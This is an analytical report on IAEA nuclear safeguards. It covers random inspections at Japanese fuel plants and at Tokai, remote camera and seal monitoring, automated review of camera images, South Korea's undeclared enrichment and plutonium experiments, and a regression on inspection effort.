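Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections to Enhance*, later calculated how an inspectorate could balance holding times against visits. They modelled a plant that enriches uranium and looked for combinations that would give a 50 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity:

| Random visits a year | Days the operator holds each cylinder |
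|---|---|
| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

Multiplying the two numbers gives roughly 200 in every row, so an operator that wants to halve its holding time must accept about twice as many visits. Boyer and colleagues thought both sides could tolerate 10 to 14 visits. They proposed cameras to record any attempt to remove cylinders between the announcement of a visit and the inspectors' arrival in the work area.

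They also considered whether random visits could catch an operator secretly enriching uranium that it had never declared. In their example, a plant has 20 per cent more capacity than its operator admits and needs 19 days to produce a significant quantity in low-enriched form. The operator avoids the 14 days of the yearly inventory check, which leaves 351 days for cheating. With *r* random visits, the chance that at least one falls within the 19 days is:

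1 − (1 − 19/351)<sup>*r*</sup>

Reaching 50 per cent takes 13 visits. Random inspections can thus reveal some undeclared activity, but only inside a plant the State has declared.

### Plutonium at Tokai

The Tokai site, which the IAEA calls JNC-1, was a harder case. It includes a reprocessing plant, a plant that converts the separated plutonium into powder, and plants that make mixed-oxide fuel from plutonium and uranium. ATOMICA predicted in 2006 that integrated safeguards would bring no large savings at plutonium plants. An IAEA advisory group had recommended keeping the one-month timeliness goal for most unirradiated mixed oxide, so the IAEA could not simply check less often once it had drawn the broader conclusion.

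Nagatani and colleagues, who worked for the site's operator, described the burden of the old schedule at one of the fuel plants. Inspectors made 11 monthly visits of 14 person-days each, for a total of 154 person-days, and spent about 25 more on the yearly inventory check. The operator spent more than twice as many person-days supporting the inspections as the inspectors spent on them, and had to stop production for 25 days a year.

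The operator proposed random inspections for this plant in 2004. The IAEA suggested covering the whole site instead, and the new approach began in August 2008 as a three-year trial. Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues explain in *The site approach* that the IAEA divides the site into sectors, each holding one kind of material, even if that material is in different plants. For example, plutonium powder waiting to leave the conversion plant is in the same sector as powder the fuel plant has just received. This makes it harder for the operator to hide a shortage in one plant by borrowing material from another.

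Unattended instruments measure nearly all the plutonium that crosses a sector boundary and send the results to IAEA offices at the site and in Tokyo. The operator also submits its accounts more often, for instance weekly, so inspectors can look for missing material without waiting for a monthly visit. Inspectors carry out 30 to 36 random inspections a year across the site, with about two hours' notice, to check the stock.

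That is roughly as many visits as before. Three of the plants had each received monthly interim inspections, or 33 a year in total if there was none in the month of a plant's inventory check. So any saving at Tokai probably came from smaller teams and shorter inspections.

Random visits created a new problem for the operator because it no longer had time to prepare. Before a monthly inspection, staff stopped the plant and moved the material into storage. During a random one, some plutonium would be in glove boxes, the sealed enclosures in which workers handle it, where inspectors could not measure it until processing had finished. The operator worked out a procedure with the Japanese government and the IAEA:

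- At 8:30, before any material starts moving, the IAEA announces the inspection.
- Within 20 minutes, the operator provides an itemized list and marks what it plans to move that day.
- By 9:00, the inspectors have chosen their sample. They start with the items due to move, so that production can continue.
- If they have chosen something already in a glove box, they watch it with portable cameras and measure it afterwards.

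The operator had to be ready every morning, but in return it could expect to avoid the 22 days of stoppages for monthly inspections, which Nagatani and colleagues equated with a month of normal production.

The scheme had limits. *Operator's Contribution on the Improvement of RII Scheme against the Process Operation* notes that the random inspections at the conversion plant were designed for periods when it was not processing plutonium, and that the parties had agreed to review them. The operator later decided to restart processing to reduce the safety risk from stored plutonium solution. Kikuchi and colleagues also warned that it would be hard to meet the one-month goal at a large plutonium plant with random inspections alone. Random inspections work at Tokai because the IAEA also has the boundary instruments and frequent accounts.

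### Inspection days before and after

The IAEA does not appear to have published a before-and-after count of its own person-days in Japan. The closest substitute is the Japanese government's count of its national inspections, which largely run alongside the IAEA's. The science ministry published figures for 2002 in 文部科学省's *最近の我が国における保障措置の実施状況* (2003) and for 2005 in 文部科学省's *我が国における保障措置活動状況等データの集計結果について* (2006). The categories differ slightly between the two years, but they can be grouped as follows:

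| National inspections, in person-days | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment and fuel plants | 357 | 344 |
| Reactors | 714 | 515 |
| Reprocessing | 661 | 836 |
| Plutonium fuel, research and other | 579 | 575 |
| Total | 2,311 | 2,270 |

Inspection effort at reactors fell by 28 per cent, but increased effort at reprocessing plants offset most of that reduction, and the total fell by less than 2 per cent. Effort at the uranium plants fell by only 13 person-days. Random inspections may have saved more than this, because they began before 2002. Osabe and Okamura's *Introduction of SNRI into an LEU Fabrication Plant* reports on experience at one Japanese plant. Okamura co-wrote it while working for the Science and Technology Agency, which the government abolished in January 2001. The uranium figures also include enrichment, and the main enrichment site, at Rokkasho, came under integrated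 safeguards only in 2011.

In the 2005 figures, national inspectors spent 29 person-days on complementary access, on top of the 2,270 they spent on inspections. The wider search for undeclared activity therefore added little to the time they spent on visits, although these figures exclude the work of analysts at IAEA headquarters.

Kikuchi and colleagues reported that national person-days at Tokai fell by about 30 per cent. They thought the IAEA might have saved a similar share, since its inspectors work alongside the national ones, but they gave no count. Two national inspectors also had to stand by in case the IAEA called a random inspection.

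### Use in other countries

At the end of 2013, the IAEA could make unannounced inspections in 23 States. Twenty had comprehensive agreements, and the other three were nuclear-weapon States that had voluntarily opened facilities to safeguards. Whether the IAEA can use unannounced or short-notice inspections depends on practical conditions, such as whether the operator can file declarations on time. The IAEA also weighs the savings in the field against the extra work at headquarters and the burden on operators.

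Japan's arrangements may change again. The country's nuclear regulator told operators in April 2026 that it expected talks with the IAEA on revising the State-level approach to begin in earnest (原子力規制庁, *保障措置関連トピックス*, 2026).

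## Remote monitoring by cameras, seals and detectors

At Tokai, instruments measure plutonium when no inspector is present and send the results to IAEA offices. The IAEA uses similar equipment in many other countries to track declared material between inspections. This monitoring can replace some visits, even in a State without the broader conclusion, because it covers the same material that inspectors would otherwise come to check.

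### From the sensor to the analyst

An unattended monitoring system keeps recording at a facility after the inspectors have left. It may include several kinds of sensor:

- A surveillance camera takes pictures at fixed intervals or when another sensor triggers it. The interval has to be shorter than the time someone would need to remove an item. If a crane takes 30 minutes to lift a fuel container out of a pool, a camera that takes a picture every five minutes will catch the operation about six times.
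- A radiation detector registers gamma rays or neutrons from passing material. Two detectors along a corridor can also show which way the material went.
- An electronic seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre that holds a lid or door shut. If someone opens or cuts the loop, the seal records the time.

Simpler seals have no electronics, so an inspector has to check them in person. The IAEA is replacing its older passive seals, which inspectors had to send back to headquarters, with a type they can verify on site.

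The operator's staff are near the equipment every day, so the IAEA must be able to tell whether anyone has interfered with it. Tamper-indicating housings show whether someone has opened them. The electronics also authenticate the data. A camera, for instance, uses a secret key to compute a digital signature for each picture, and if someone changes the picture, the signature no longer matches. Time stamps and sequence numbers reveal missing or repeated pictures.

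Encryption stops outsiders from reading the data on its way to the IAEA, which matters to operators with commercial secrets and to States worried about security. Neither encryption nor digital signing can show that the scene in front of the lens is real. Someone could hold up a photograph of an undisturbed storage hall, and the camera would sign the picture of it as usual. A second sensor, such as a radiation detector, makes this deception harder.

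The equipment sends its data to IAEA headquarters or a regional office. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency now collects data directly from cameras and radiation sensors where it can. If the equipment also stores the data locally and inspectors can later retrieve it, a broken connection only delays the information.

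Reviewers then compare the data with the operator's declarations. If the operator reports moving a fuel container on Tuesday morning, the seal should have opened that morning, the detector should have registered the container passing, and the camera should show the crane at work. If the detector registers a container on Thursday but the operator has declared no movement, the IAEA has to ask why.

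With remote transmission, inspectors don't have to collect recordings on site, and they can see early when equipment is deteriorating. The IAEA can also use the connection to check that its devices are still where it installed them. People still have to travel to install, service and repair equipment. Inspectors also have to measure the material first, because a camera pointed at a closed container cannot show what is inside.

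### Continuity of knowledge

The IAEA uses all this equipment to maintain continuity of knowledge. It has continuity of knowledge about an item if an unbroken and authentic record shows that nobody has moved, replaced or altered the item since inspectors last verified it. Inspectors can then rely on their earlier measurement.

If the record has a gap, they may have to measure again. Take a pool with 1,000 spent fuel assemblies, and suppose that the cameras fail for long enough for someone to take two, enough for a significant quantity of plutonium, and leave dummies in their place. If inspectors choose assemblies at random and a measurement always exposes a dummy, their chance of finding at least one after measuring *n* assemblies is:

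1 − [(1,000 − *n*) × (999 − *n*)] / (1,000 × 999)

The table shows the work this requires, assuming that two inspectors work together and need two minutes per assembly:

| Chance of finding a dummy | Assemblies to measure | Hours of measurement | Person-days of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 106 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 293 | 9.8 | 4 |
| 90% | 684 | 22.8 | 6 |

The measuring times are invented, but the number of assemblies follows from the size of the pool. Even a short gap could require this much work, because the inspectors do not know which assemblies someone might have taken. A robot that the IAEA has authorized for spent fuel pools could reduce the work. It floats on the water and examines the faint blue Cherenkov light that the fuel produces.

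A gap in monitoring is more serious at a dry store, because thick containers surround the fuel and inspectors cannot easily reach it. The IAEA therefore uses two containment or surveillance measures at some of these stores, so that one can preserve continuity of knowledge if the other fails. It has approved such arrangements in Argentina and Brazil. It has also installed laser curtains at five facilities in four States. These detect anyone entering a defined area and can replace the seals on individual containers.

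The IAEA will have no practical way to measure spent fuel again once it is buried in Finland's repository. The agency is working with the European Commission on software to analyse the repository's monitoring data in near real time, which should help inspectors resolve a problem while they can still reach the fuel.

The IAEA reports that its cameras, detectors and electronic seals exceeded 99.9 per cent availability in the year to June 2025. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of system failures to uses, so the figure means fewer than one failure per thousand uses. It does not measure the share of time the equipment worked, how long failures lasted, or how much material inspectors had to measure again.

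### Growth and savings

In 1998 the IAEA began using systems with remote transmission. By 2013 it had 278 of them at 123 facilities. In 2022 it received more than 1,790 data streams from 32 States, and for 2024 it counted 1,927 from 167 facilities, again in 32 States. One system can produce several streams, so growth is better measured by the number of facilities, which rose by 36 per cent between 2013 and 2024.

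Cameras are more widespread than remote transmission. At the end of 2024, the IAEA had 1,359 cameras at 231 facilities, at least 64 of which had no remote transmission. It received remote data from about 12 per cent of the 1,388 facilities and other locations under safeguards. Many of the rest hold too little material to justify the equipment.

The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010, or about an eighth of the time Japan's national inspectors spent on inspections in 2005. If the IAEA had already had equipment at all 123 facilities it counted in 2013, the saving would have been only a little over two person-days per facility.

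The modest saving makes sense if inspectors often had to visit anyway. An inspector who comes to measure fuel can collect the camera recordings on the same trip, so sending them electronically saves little time. The saving is larger if inspectors would have come only to collect data or check that nothing had moved. The IAEA also has to subtract the work of maintaining the equipment and reviewing the data, which person-days of inspection do not include. Across all States, integrated safeguards have had a clearer effect on inspection effort than remote data.

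Larger reductions in inspection work can take years, as they have in Canada. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2023) describes a plan to install more cameras and unattended systems at Canadian reactors and the dry stores for their spent fuel. The IAEA expected better monitoring of fuel transfers and thought it might need fewer inspectors on site. Two years later, it had finished installing cameras at one site but was still discussing equipment and funding for others.

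New plants can include monitoring equipment from the start. Japan is building a large plant for mixed-oxide fuel, where the IAEA intends to rely heavily on unattended measurements and remote transmission. Frequent information is especially valuable there because the timeliness goal for plutonium is one month.

### The pandemic and the war in Ukraine

During the COVID-19 pandemic, data from unattended systems helped the IAEA maintain continuity of knowledge, but inspectors kept travelling. Some drove across Europe, and the IAEA chartered flights for others. In 2021, quarantine added 2,136 calendar days to inspectors' time in the field, equal to more than 14 per cent of that year's total person-days in the field. The IAEA would hardly have accepted this burden if its sensors could have replaced the inspectors.

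The war in Ukraine has threatened data connections as well as inspectors' visits. In March 2022, after Russian forces took control of the Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhya nuclear sites, the IAEA stopped receiving data from its monitoring systems at both. It later restored the connections, but lost the one to Zaporizhzhya again that summer. Each time, the IAEA could not tell whether its equipment was still working until the connection returned or inspectors went to the site.

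Zaporizhzhya's power supply is also fragile. The IAEA (2025) reports that on 4 July 2025 the plant lost all external power for the ninth time since the war began and relied on diesel generators for almost four hours. Monitoring equipment needs electricity too, so continuity of knowledge during such an outage may depend on backup power and local storage.

The IAEA nevertheless considers its remote systems vital in Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access. The systems have also allowed three power plants to resume the spent fuel shipments to a central store at Chornobyl that were suspended in 2022. The IAEA relies on unattended monitoring with remote transmission at the store.

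Remote systems did not make visits to Ukraine unnecessary. The IAEA still sent missions there, and in the year to June 2024 it supplied them with armoured vests, helmets, sleeping bags, food and medical kits. The IAEA's equipment met its worldwide availability target during the war, but the agency still stopped drawing the broader conclusion for Ukraine, which is that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities.

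### Automated review of camera images

More cameras produce more pictures to review, almost all of which show nothing of interest. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority, review recordings in Luxembourg. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, developed a tool for them, which it describes in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026).

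Inspectors train the tool to find periods when something relevant may have happened, then review those periods themselves and decide what the images show. In the centre's example, the tool reduced the events for manual review over six months from 700 to 11.

That figure measures how much work the tool saves. For safeguards, the share of relevant events it misses is at least as important. The Joint Research Centre writes that the tool still spots "everything that matters" and that inspectors test each model at length, but it gives no miss rate. Even if all 11 remaining events were relevant and the tool had missed none, that result alone would be weak evidence of a low miss rate, because a tool that missed 24 per cent of relevant events would still catch all 11 about one time in twenty. Inspectors would need about 300 relevant events without a miss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that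 the miss rate was below 1 per cent.

Inspectors can collect many recordings of ordinary fuel movements but have few or none of real diversions. A State that wanted to divert fuel would try to avoid anything the tool had learned to flag. Inspectors can check whether the tool misses such movements by staging unusual ones and by reviewing a random sample of the periods it did not flag.

The IAEA has developed similar software, which by mid-2025 it had authorized at seven facilities in Canada and validated for one in Japan. It also planned to add the Joint Research Centre's tool to its own review program, where the two methods of recognizing objects would complement each other. Automated review mainly saves time in the office, but it can reduce visits indirectly, because reviewers who finish sooner can use the images to detect a diversion in time instead of reconstructing it months later.

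### What the sensors cannot see

Fast, reliable monitoring could fix much of the weakness in the one-year goal for spent fuel. If cameras and seals raised the chance of timely detection at a reactor from the 5 per cent in the earlier example to 90 per cent, the search for hidden reprocessing plants would not have to make up for the dropped visits. To meet a goal shorter than a year, however, the IAEA would have to review the data within days or weeks and send someone quickly when it found a problem.

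Sensors are much less useful for finding undeclared facilities, because the IAEA can install them only in places it knows about. They can reveal some undeclared activity inside a declared plant. For example, the IAEA has received an unattended system that measures the enrichment and quantity of uranium in cylinders at enrichment plants, which could expose uranium enriched beyond the declared level. To look for undeclared facilities, the IAEA needs other information, such as commercial satellite images. It acquired more than 2,800 of these in 2025, according to Xinhua.

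The IAEA also needs the operator to provide space, power and a connection for its equipment, and the State to let technicians in to install and maintain it. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved routine remote transmission at light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates.

At the end of 2024, the IAEA shared the use of 411 cameras that State or regional authorities owned. Sharing avoids installing two cameras at the same door, but the IAEA then has to make sure that the owner cannot alter the data.

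Even if the IAEA owns a camera, the host State controls the building around it. Authentication can reveal that someone has changed a recording, but it cannot make a State hand the recording over, as the IAEA found when Iran withheld camera data. Inspectors cannot use recordings to show that the material is still in place until they receive them, even if the camera kept working.

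## South Korea's undeclared experiments and its later broader conclusion

In October 2001 South Korea agreed to remote monitoring at its light-water reactors. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had separated plutonium and enriched uranium without telling the IAEA. None of this work took place at a power reactor, so cameras above the fuel pools could not have recorded it. The IAEA investigated for nearly four years before it drew the broader conclusion for South Korea and reduced its inspections there.

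### The experiments

South Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement had been in force since 1975, so the country already had to report all work with nuclear material. It signed an Additional Protocol in June 1999, and the protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004. The Director General described the undeclared experiments to the Board that November in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

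In the most recent experiments, in 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) in Daejeon vaporized uranium metal and used lasers to separate out uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. They obtained about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium from 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium, with an average enrichment of 10.2 per cent and a maximum of 77 per cent. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and light-water reactors usually run on less than 5 per cent. The IAEA's preliminary samples also showed an average of about 10 per cent.

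These experiments ran from January to May 2000, starting about seven months after South Korea signed the Protocol. KAERI had been doing laser-related work with uranium since 1993. The metal for the enrichment came from about 154 kilograms that South Korean scientists had produced in the 1980s and never reported.

The plutonium work was much older. In 1981 scientists irradiated a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in a research reactor in Seoul. In April and May 1982 they dissolved it in a hot cell and tried to separate the plutonium. South Korea put the amount of plutonium in the assembly at 0.7 grams, and the IAEA's estimate was of the same order of magnitude. Scientists would have needed more than 11,000 such assemblies to produce eight kilograms.

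South Korea said its government had not known of or authorized the experiments. The skills involved were more worrying than the small quantities of material, especially since South Korea had, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA South Korean Concerns Resolved*, started a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and dropped it under American pressure.

### How each activity came to light

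| Activity | When | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment trial with 700 grams of uranium | 1979–1981 | It asked South Korea about open-source information and received an account in October 2004 |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | It found particles in environmental samples in 1997, and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004 |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | It discovered part of this work only during its inspections in 2004 |
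| Laser enrichment | 2000 | South Korea disclosed it in August 2004, after refusing two requests for visits |

Routine safeguards failed most clearly with the small fuel assembly in Seoul. The IAEA knew that it existed and that South Korea had irradiated it. On 31 May 1982 South Korea's inventory list still placed it in the reactor core, although scientists had already dissolved it. The next year South Korea wrote it off as a discarded assembly that had never been irradiated. No inspection exposed either false entry. An inspector who looked for the assembly might have found it missing, but 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium would have been a low priority. Inspectors had no entry to check for the laser experiments, because the uranium metal had never been in the accounts.

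The IAEA found the first physical evidence of the plutonium work in November 1997, when environmental samples from the Seoul hot cells showed two particles of irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium. Nothing South Korea had declared could explain them. The IAEA had little experience with such samples and treated the result cautiously, so it did not raise the matter with South Korea until December 1999. South Korea did not acknowledge separating any plutonium. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004, more than six years after the first result.

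The IAEA also had questions about the lasers, and asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. Both requests were for voluntary access, and South Korea refused them. Inspectors visited the centre in March 2004, once the Protocol was in force, but South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration. It still denied that the laser programme had used nuclear material.

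KAERI told the science ministry about the enrichment only in late June 2004, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. The government disclosed the enrichment to the IAEA on 23 August, along with the declaration.

South Korea should have reported the enrichment under its 1975 agreement, but the Protocol made it harder to leave it unreported, because it also covers every building on a nuclear site and fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. KAERI was still using lasers to separate isotopes of other elements, and some of its new lasers could have been suitable for enriching uranium. The government therefore had to consider what to tell the IAEA about the programme, knowing that inspectors would soon be able to take samples at KAERI.

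Even then, the August declaration left out some of the work on uranium metal, which inspectors uncovered during their visits that autumn.

### The investigation and the Board's response

The IAEA sent inspectors to South Korea a week after the disclosure, and again in September and November. They interviewed scientists, took samples and put seals on the dismantled equipment. They also visited a chemical plant, companies that had made laser components, and a former coal mine from which South Korea said it had extracted uranium. Samples of the uranium said to come from the mine were depleted, whereas uranium extracted from ore should be natural. The IAEA could not confirm how much metal South Korea had produced, because South Korea had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

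The Director General called South Korea's failures to report "a matter of serious concern", but found no indication that the experiments had continued. On 26 November 2004 the Board agreed. It welcomed South Korea's cooperation and said the case showed the "utility of the Additional Protocol" (IAEA, 2004). It did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the United Nations Security Council.

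Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, thought the Board's decision was a mistake. He argued in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that South Korea had clearly violated its agreement, since it had done sensitive work over many years and had at first acted in ways that could be seen as concealment. He thought politics had played a dominant role in the decision. South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and the Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance for much more serious violations.

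According to Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), South Korea lobbied hard in Washington against a referral because it did not want to be equated with North Korea and Iran. The Board had a milder option, which it had used earlier in 2004 when it reported Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only". Goldschmidt proposed that the Board retroactively report South Korea in the same way.

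The Board's leniency affects whether other States come forward, because a government that finds undeclared work in its own laboratories has more reason to report it if it expects mild treatment. But South Korea was treated mildly after years of denials and refused visits, so another State might conclude that it can wait to report until inspectors are close to discovering the work.

### The path to the broader conclusion

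The IAEA's public safeguards statement for 2004 counted South Korea, without naming it, among three States that had failed to report past nuclear activities. For 2005 and 2006, the IAEA said that it was still evaluating whether South Korea had undeclared material or activities. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) explains that the IAEA may make extensive use of complementary access after a State's first declaration, and that it draws the broader conclusion only after resolving all questions and inconsistencies.

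In June 2008 the IAEA announced the broader conclusion for South Korea, based on its evaluation for 2007. In *Integrated Safeguards at KAERI-Daejeon Site*, Kim and Lee (2008) took this to mean that the IAEA had resolved its questions about the past experiments. Findlay complains that the IAEA's statements were so hard to follow that few outsiders would have noticed the change.

South Korea and the IAEA began preparing for integrated safeguards in March 2005, while the evaluation was still open. The new arrangements took effect on 1 July 2008.

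### Fewer visits and more work for the operator

Yeo, in *The Experience of National Safeguards Inspections under the Integrated Safeguards in Korea*, describes the new schedule from the viewpoint of the national inspectorate, and Kim and Lee give the figures for KAERI:

| Place | Before July 2008 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactors | an interim inspection every three months | a 20 per cent chance each year of a random inspection, with 24 hours' notice |
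| Fuel plant | an interim inspection every three months | two random inspections a year, with two hours' notice |
| KAERI's Daejeon site | 16 IAEA inspections a year | 8 IAEA inspections a year |
| Transfers of spent fuel to dry storage at heavy-water reactors | inspectors watched | unattended instruments, mailbox declarations and short-notice inspections |

The reactors and the fuel plant also kept their yearly inventory checks. Each reactor had the same odds of a random visit as in the earlier ten-reactor example, or one every five years on average.

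The IAEA expected its total inspection effort in South Korea to fall by about half. Yeo reports a saving of about 30 person-days from July to December 2008, but without a baseline, that saving cannot be compared with the expected reduction.

The IAEA had already been sending fewer inspectors to the light-water reactors. Under the 2001 agreement on remote monitoring, inspectors from the IAEA, the national inspectorate or both could carry out the quarterly inspections. If the IAEA did not attend, the national inspectors sent it their report and the plant's records, which it compared with data from its own cameras and seals. *Implementation of the Enhanced Cooperation between the ROK and the IAEA* (Ahn and Heo, 2018) describes the arrangement as a great success. The IAEA agreed to it four years after finding the unexplained plutonium in Seoul. Like the random inspections at Japan's fuel plants,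 the arrangement did not require the broader conclusion first.

At KAERI, where scientists had secretly enriched uranium, the IAEA halved its inspections in return for much more information. This meant more work for the operator and the State. The institute began sending monthly, quarterly and annual information in advance, and replaced its paper records with an online system so that it could produce an inventory list at short notice. Kim and Lee expected KAERI to take a physical inventory four times a year instead of once, and national inspections to rise from about 16 to 20. They called for a national policy to reduce inefficient safeguards work.

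South Korea also offered to take on more of the inspection work. *Methodology Study on the Enhanced Cooperation under Integrated Safeguards in the ROK* (Jeon, Yeo and Yoon, 2009) proposed that national and IAEA inspectors divide the measurements, share the results and split equipment costs equally, but draw their own conclusions. A 2012 agreement extended cooperation to all 44 of the country's nuclear facilities. Ahn and Heo list further information that South Korea could supply, including uranium mine output, environmental data and profiles of companies and universities involved in nuclear work. Unlike reactor records, such data could help the IAEA look for undeclared activity.

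*Enhanced Co-Operation Between the IAEA and the ROK SSAC on the Safeguards* (Park and Lim, 2018) reports that the IAEA ended remote monitoring at the light-water reactors in 2016. The agency now relies on unannounced inspections and temporary cameras. Ahn and Heo write that the IAEA's "technical activities" at these reactors fell by 80 per cent in 2015 and 2016 compared with 2014, but do not say what these activities include. The IAEA could end remote monitoring partly because the timeliness goal for spent fuel was now a year, so it had less need for a continuous record between inspections.

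The inspection schedule may need another revision if South Korea acquires new fuel-cycle plants. Orta (2026) reports that a November 2025 joint US–South Korean fact sheet appeared to reopen talks on civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The two governments met in Seoul in June 2026 to discuss nuclear cooperation, according to the ROK-US Policy Brief's *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). A declared reprocessing plant would weaken the case for inspecting South Korea's reactors so rarely, as one does in Japan.

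### Detection or disclosure

Experts disagreed from the start about the lesson of the case. The Nautilus Institute's *Hayes Says ROK Cover-Up Demonstrated Importance of Inspections* (2004) quotes Peter Hayes and four co-authors, who argued that the Protocol's inspection provisions worked and that environmental sampling had forced the disclosure. But Sokolski said in The New York Sun's *IAEA to Detail S. Korea’s Secret Uranium Project* that the case confirmed that the IAEA often cannot learn of a violation unless the violator cooperates.

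The timing supports Hayes and his co-authors on the laser experiments. South Korea refused visits while it was free to do so, then disclosed the enrichment when inspectors were about to gain the right to take samples. KAERI had kept the contaminated equipment, so sampling might well have exposed the work. More frequent inspections of declared fuel would not have helped. The plutonium finding supports better sampling at known sites rather than wider declarations, because the IAEA found the particles at a declared reactor more than six years before the Protocol entered into force.

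Sokolski's argument is strongest on the question of proof. Before South Korea's admissions, the IAEA had found unexplained particles in Seoul and knew of a laser programme where it had not been allowed to take samples. Its 2004 report mentions no physical evidence of laser enrichment obtained before the admissions. A more determined State could have kept refusing access, destroyed the equipment or moved the work to a building with no known link to nuclear research.

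If South Korea's government did not know about the experiments, the duty to declare was useful because it made the ministry responsible for finding out what its own scientists had done. The same duty would not help expose a weapons programme run by the government itself, because the officials preparing the declaration could leave the programme out.

However, the IAEA does not need proof of a violation to keep up its inspections. It can withhold the broader conclusion over an unanswered question, and South Korea did not come under integrated safeguards while such questions were open. This protects against a State that leaves traces and refuses to explain them, but it fails if the IAEA has no reason to ask. If the hot cells had been clean and the laser programme unknown, the IAEA might have drawn the broader conclusion years earlier and cut its inspections while the experiments were still secret.

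The small scale of the work also limits what the case can show about detecting a weapons programme. A plant producing kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium would need far more equipment and staff and would probably leave more traces, so the IAEA's failure to notice 200 milligrams is weak evidence that it would miss such a plant. Inspectors already knew where the hot cells in Seoul were, so the IAEA's success there is equally weak evidence that it would find one.

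## Inspection days and costs across all States

The IAEA expected integrated safeguards to cut its inspection effort in South Korea by about half, but worldwide, person-days of inspection rose unevenly between 1980 and 2022, and the number of inspections levelled off only in the mid-2000s. Over the same period, States built more nuclear facilities and accumulated more spent fuel, so the IAEA would probably have needed more days without the reductions.

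Estimates of the saving range from several hundred days a year to about 12,000. The low estimates are much more believable.

### A regression on 43 years of data

The highest estimate comes from a regression published in 2024, the first systematic statistical test of the question. It uses the IAEA's annual reports and safeguards statements for 1980 to 2022 to relate each year's person-days of inspection to eight variables:

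- the amount of nuclear material under safeguards, in significant quantities;
- the number of facilities under safeguards;
- the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants, which take the most work to inspect;
- the number of Additional Protocols in force;
- the number of States under integrated safeguards;
- the number of remote data streams;
- spending from voluntary contributions, which can pay for equipment and training but not directly for inspections;
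- the calendar year, to allow for steady growth.

In simplified form, the model is:

person-days = constant + *a* × States under integrated safeguards + *b* × Additional Protocols + *c* × remote data streams + …

The regression finds the coefficients that best reproduce the 43 yearly totals. Each coefficient estimates the change in person-days when its variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The author expected integrated safeguards, remote data and voluntary contributions to reduce person-days.

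As a check, the author ran the same model with the number of inspections in place of person-days. The results were:

| Variable | Person-days of inspection | Number of inspections, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Each added State under integrated safeguards | about 176 fewer | no significant effect |
| Each added Additional Protocol | an increase of similar size | a significant decrease |
| Each added remote data stream | about 2.5 more | no significant effect |
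| Voluntary contributions | no significant effect | no significant effect |

Only integrated safeguards had the expected effect on person-days. That effect remained when the author removed the weaker variables, leaving only integrated safeguards, Additional Protocols and the year.

The estimate that each remote data stream adds 2.5 person-days is hard to take literally. It implies that the 1,790 streams in 2022 added nearly 4,500 person-days, whereas the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved 277 in 2010. The paper suggests that inspectors may use the time they save for other work in the field. Alternatively, the IAEA may install the equipment where it has the most to inspect, so that the number of streams rises with the workload without causing it.

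The check on inspection counts is a bigger problem for the main result. If integrated safeguards had saved 176 person-days per State, mostly by removing routine visits, the number of inspections should have fallen too. A fall of about ten inspections per State appeared only in models that left out the Additional Protocol and the measures of how much there was to inspect. These models explained little of the variation between years, and the paper warns against using them for predictions.

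The fit of the inspection-count models is also odd. The version the author selected for the best balance of fit and simplicity explained 59 per cent of the variation, while one with only three variables explained 92 per cent. This could not happen if both used the same years. Some variables had gaps of several years, so dropping them probably added years to the calculation. The models may therefore describe different periods.

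### Why 176 days per State is too high

The IAEA applied integrated safeguards in 69 States in 2022. Multiplying the coefficient by that number gives the total saving:

69 × 176.4 ≈ 12,200 person-days a year

According to the IAEA's head of safeguards, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. Calendar days are a looser measure than person-days of inspection because they can include days without access to a facility, such as days in quarantine. Even so, the regression implies that the IAEA would have needed almost twice as much time in the field without integrated safeguards.

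Many of the 69 States have almost no nuclear material, so the IAEA had little inspection work to cut there. Under the standard agreement, a State whose only facility is one research reactor can be inspected for at most 50 person-days a year. The IAEA could not save 176 days in such a State even if it stopped inspecting. To make up the difference, it would have to save far more than the average in States with large nuclear industries.

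The figures from Japan and South Korea suggest they did not. The total for Japan's national inspectors fell by only 41 person-days between 2002 and 2005, and Yeo's figure for South Korea is equivalent to a saving of about 60 a year. The two countries have some of the largest nuclear industries under integrated safeguards, but neither saving is close to 176.

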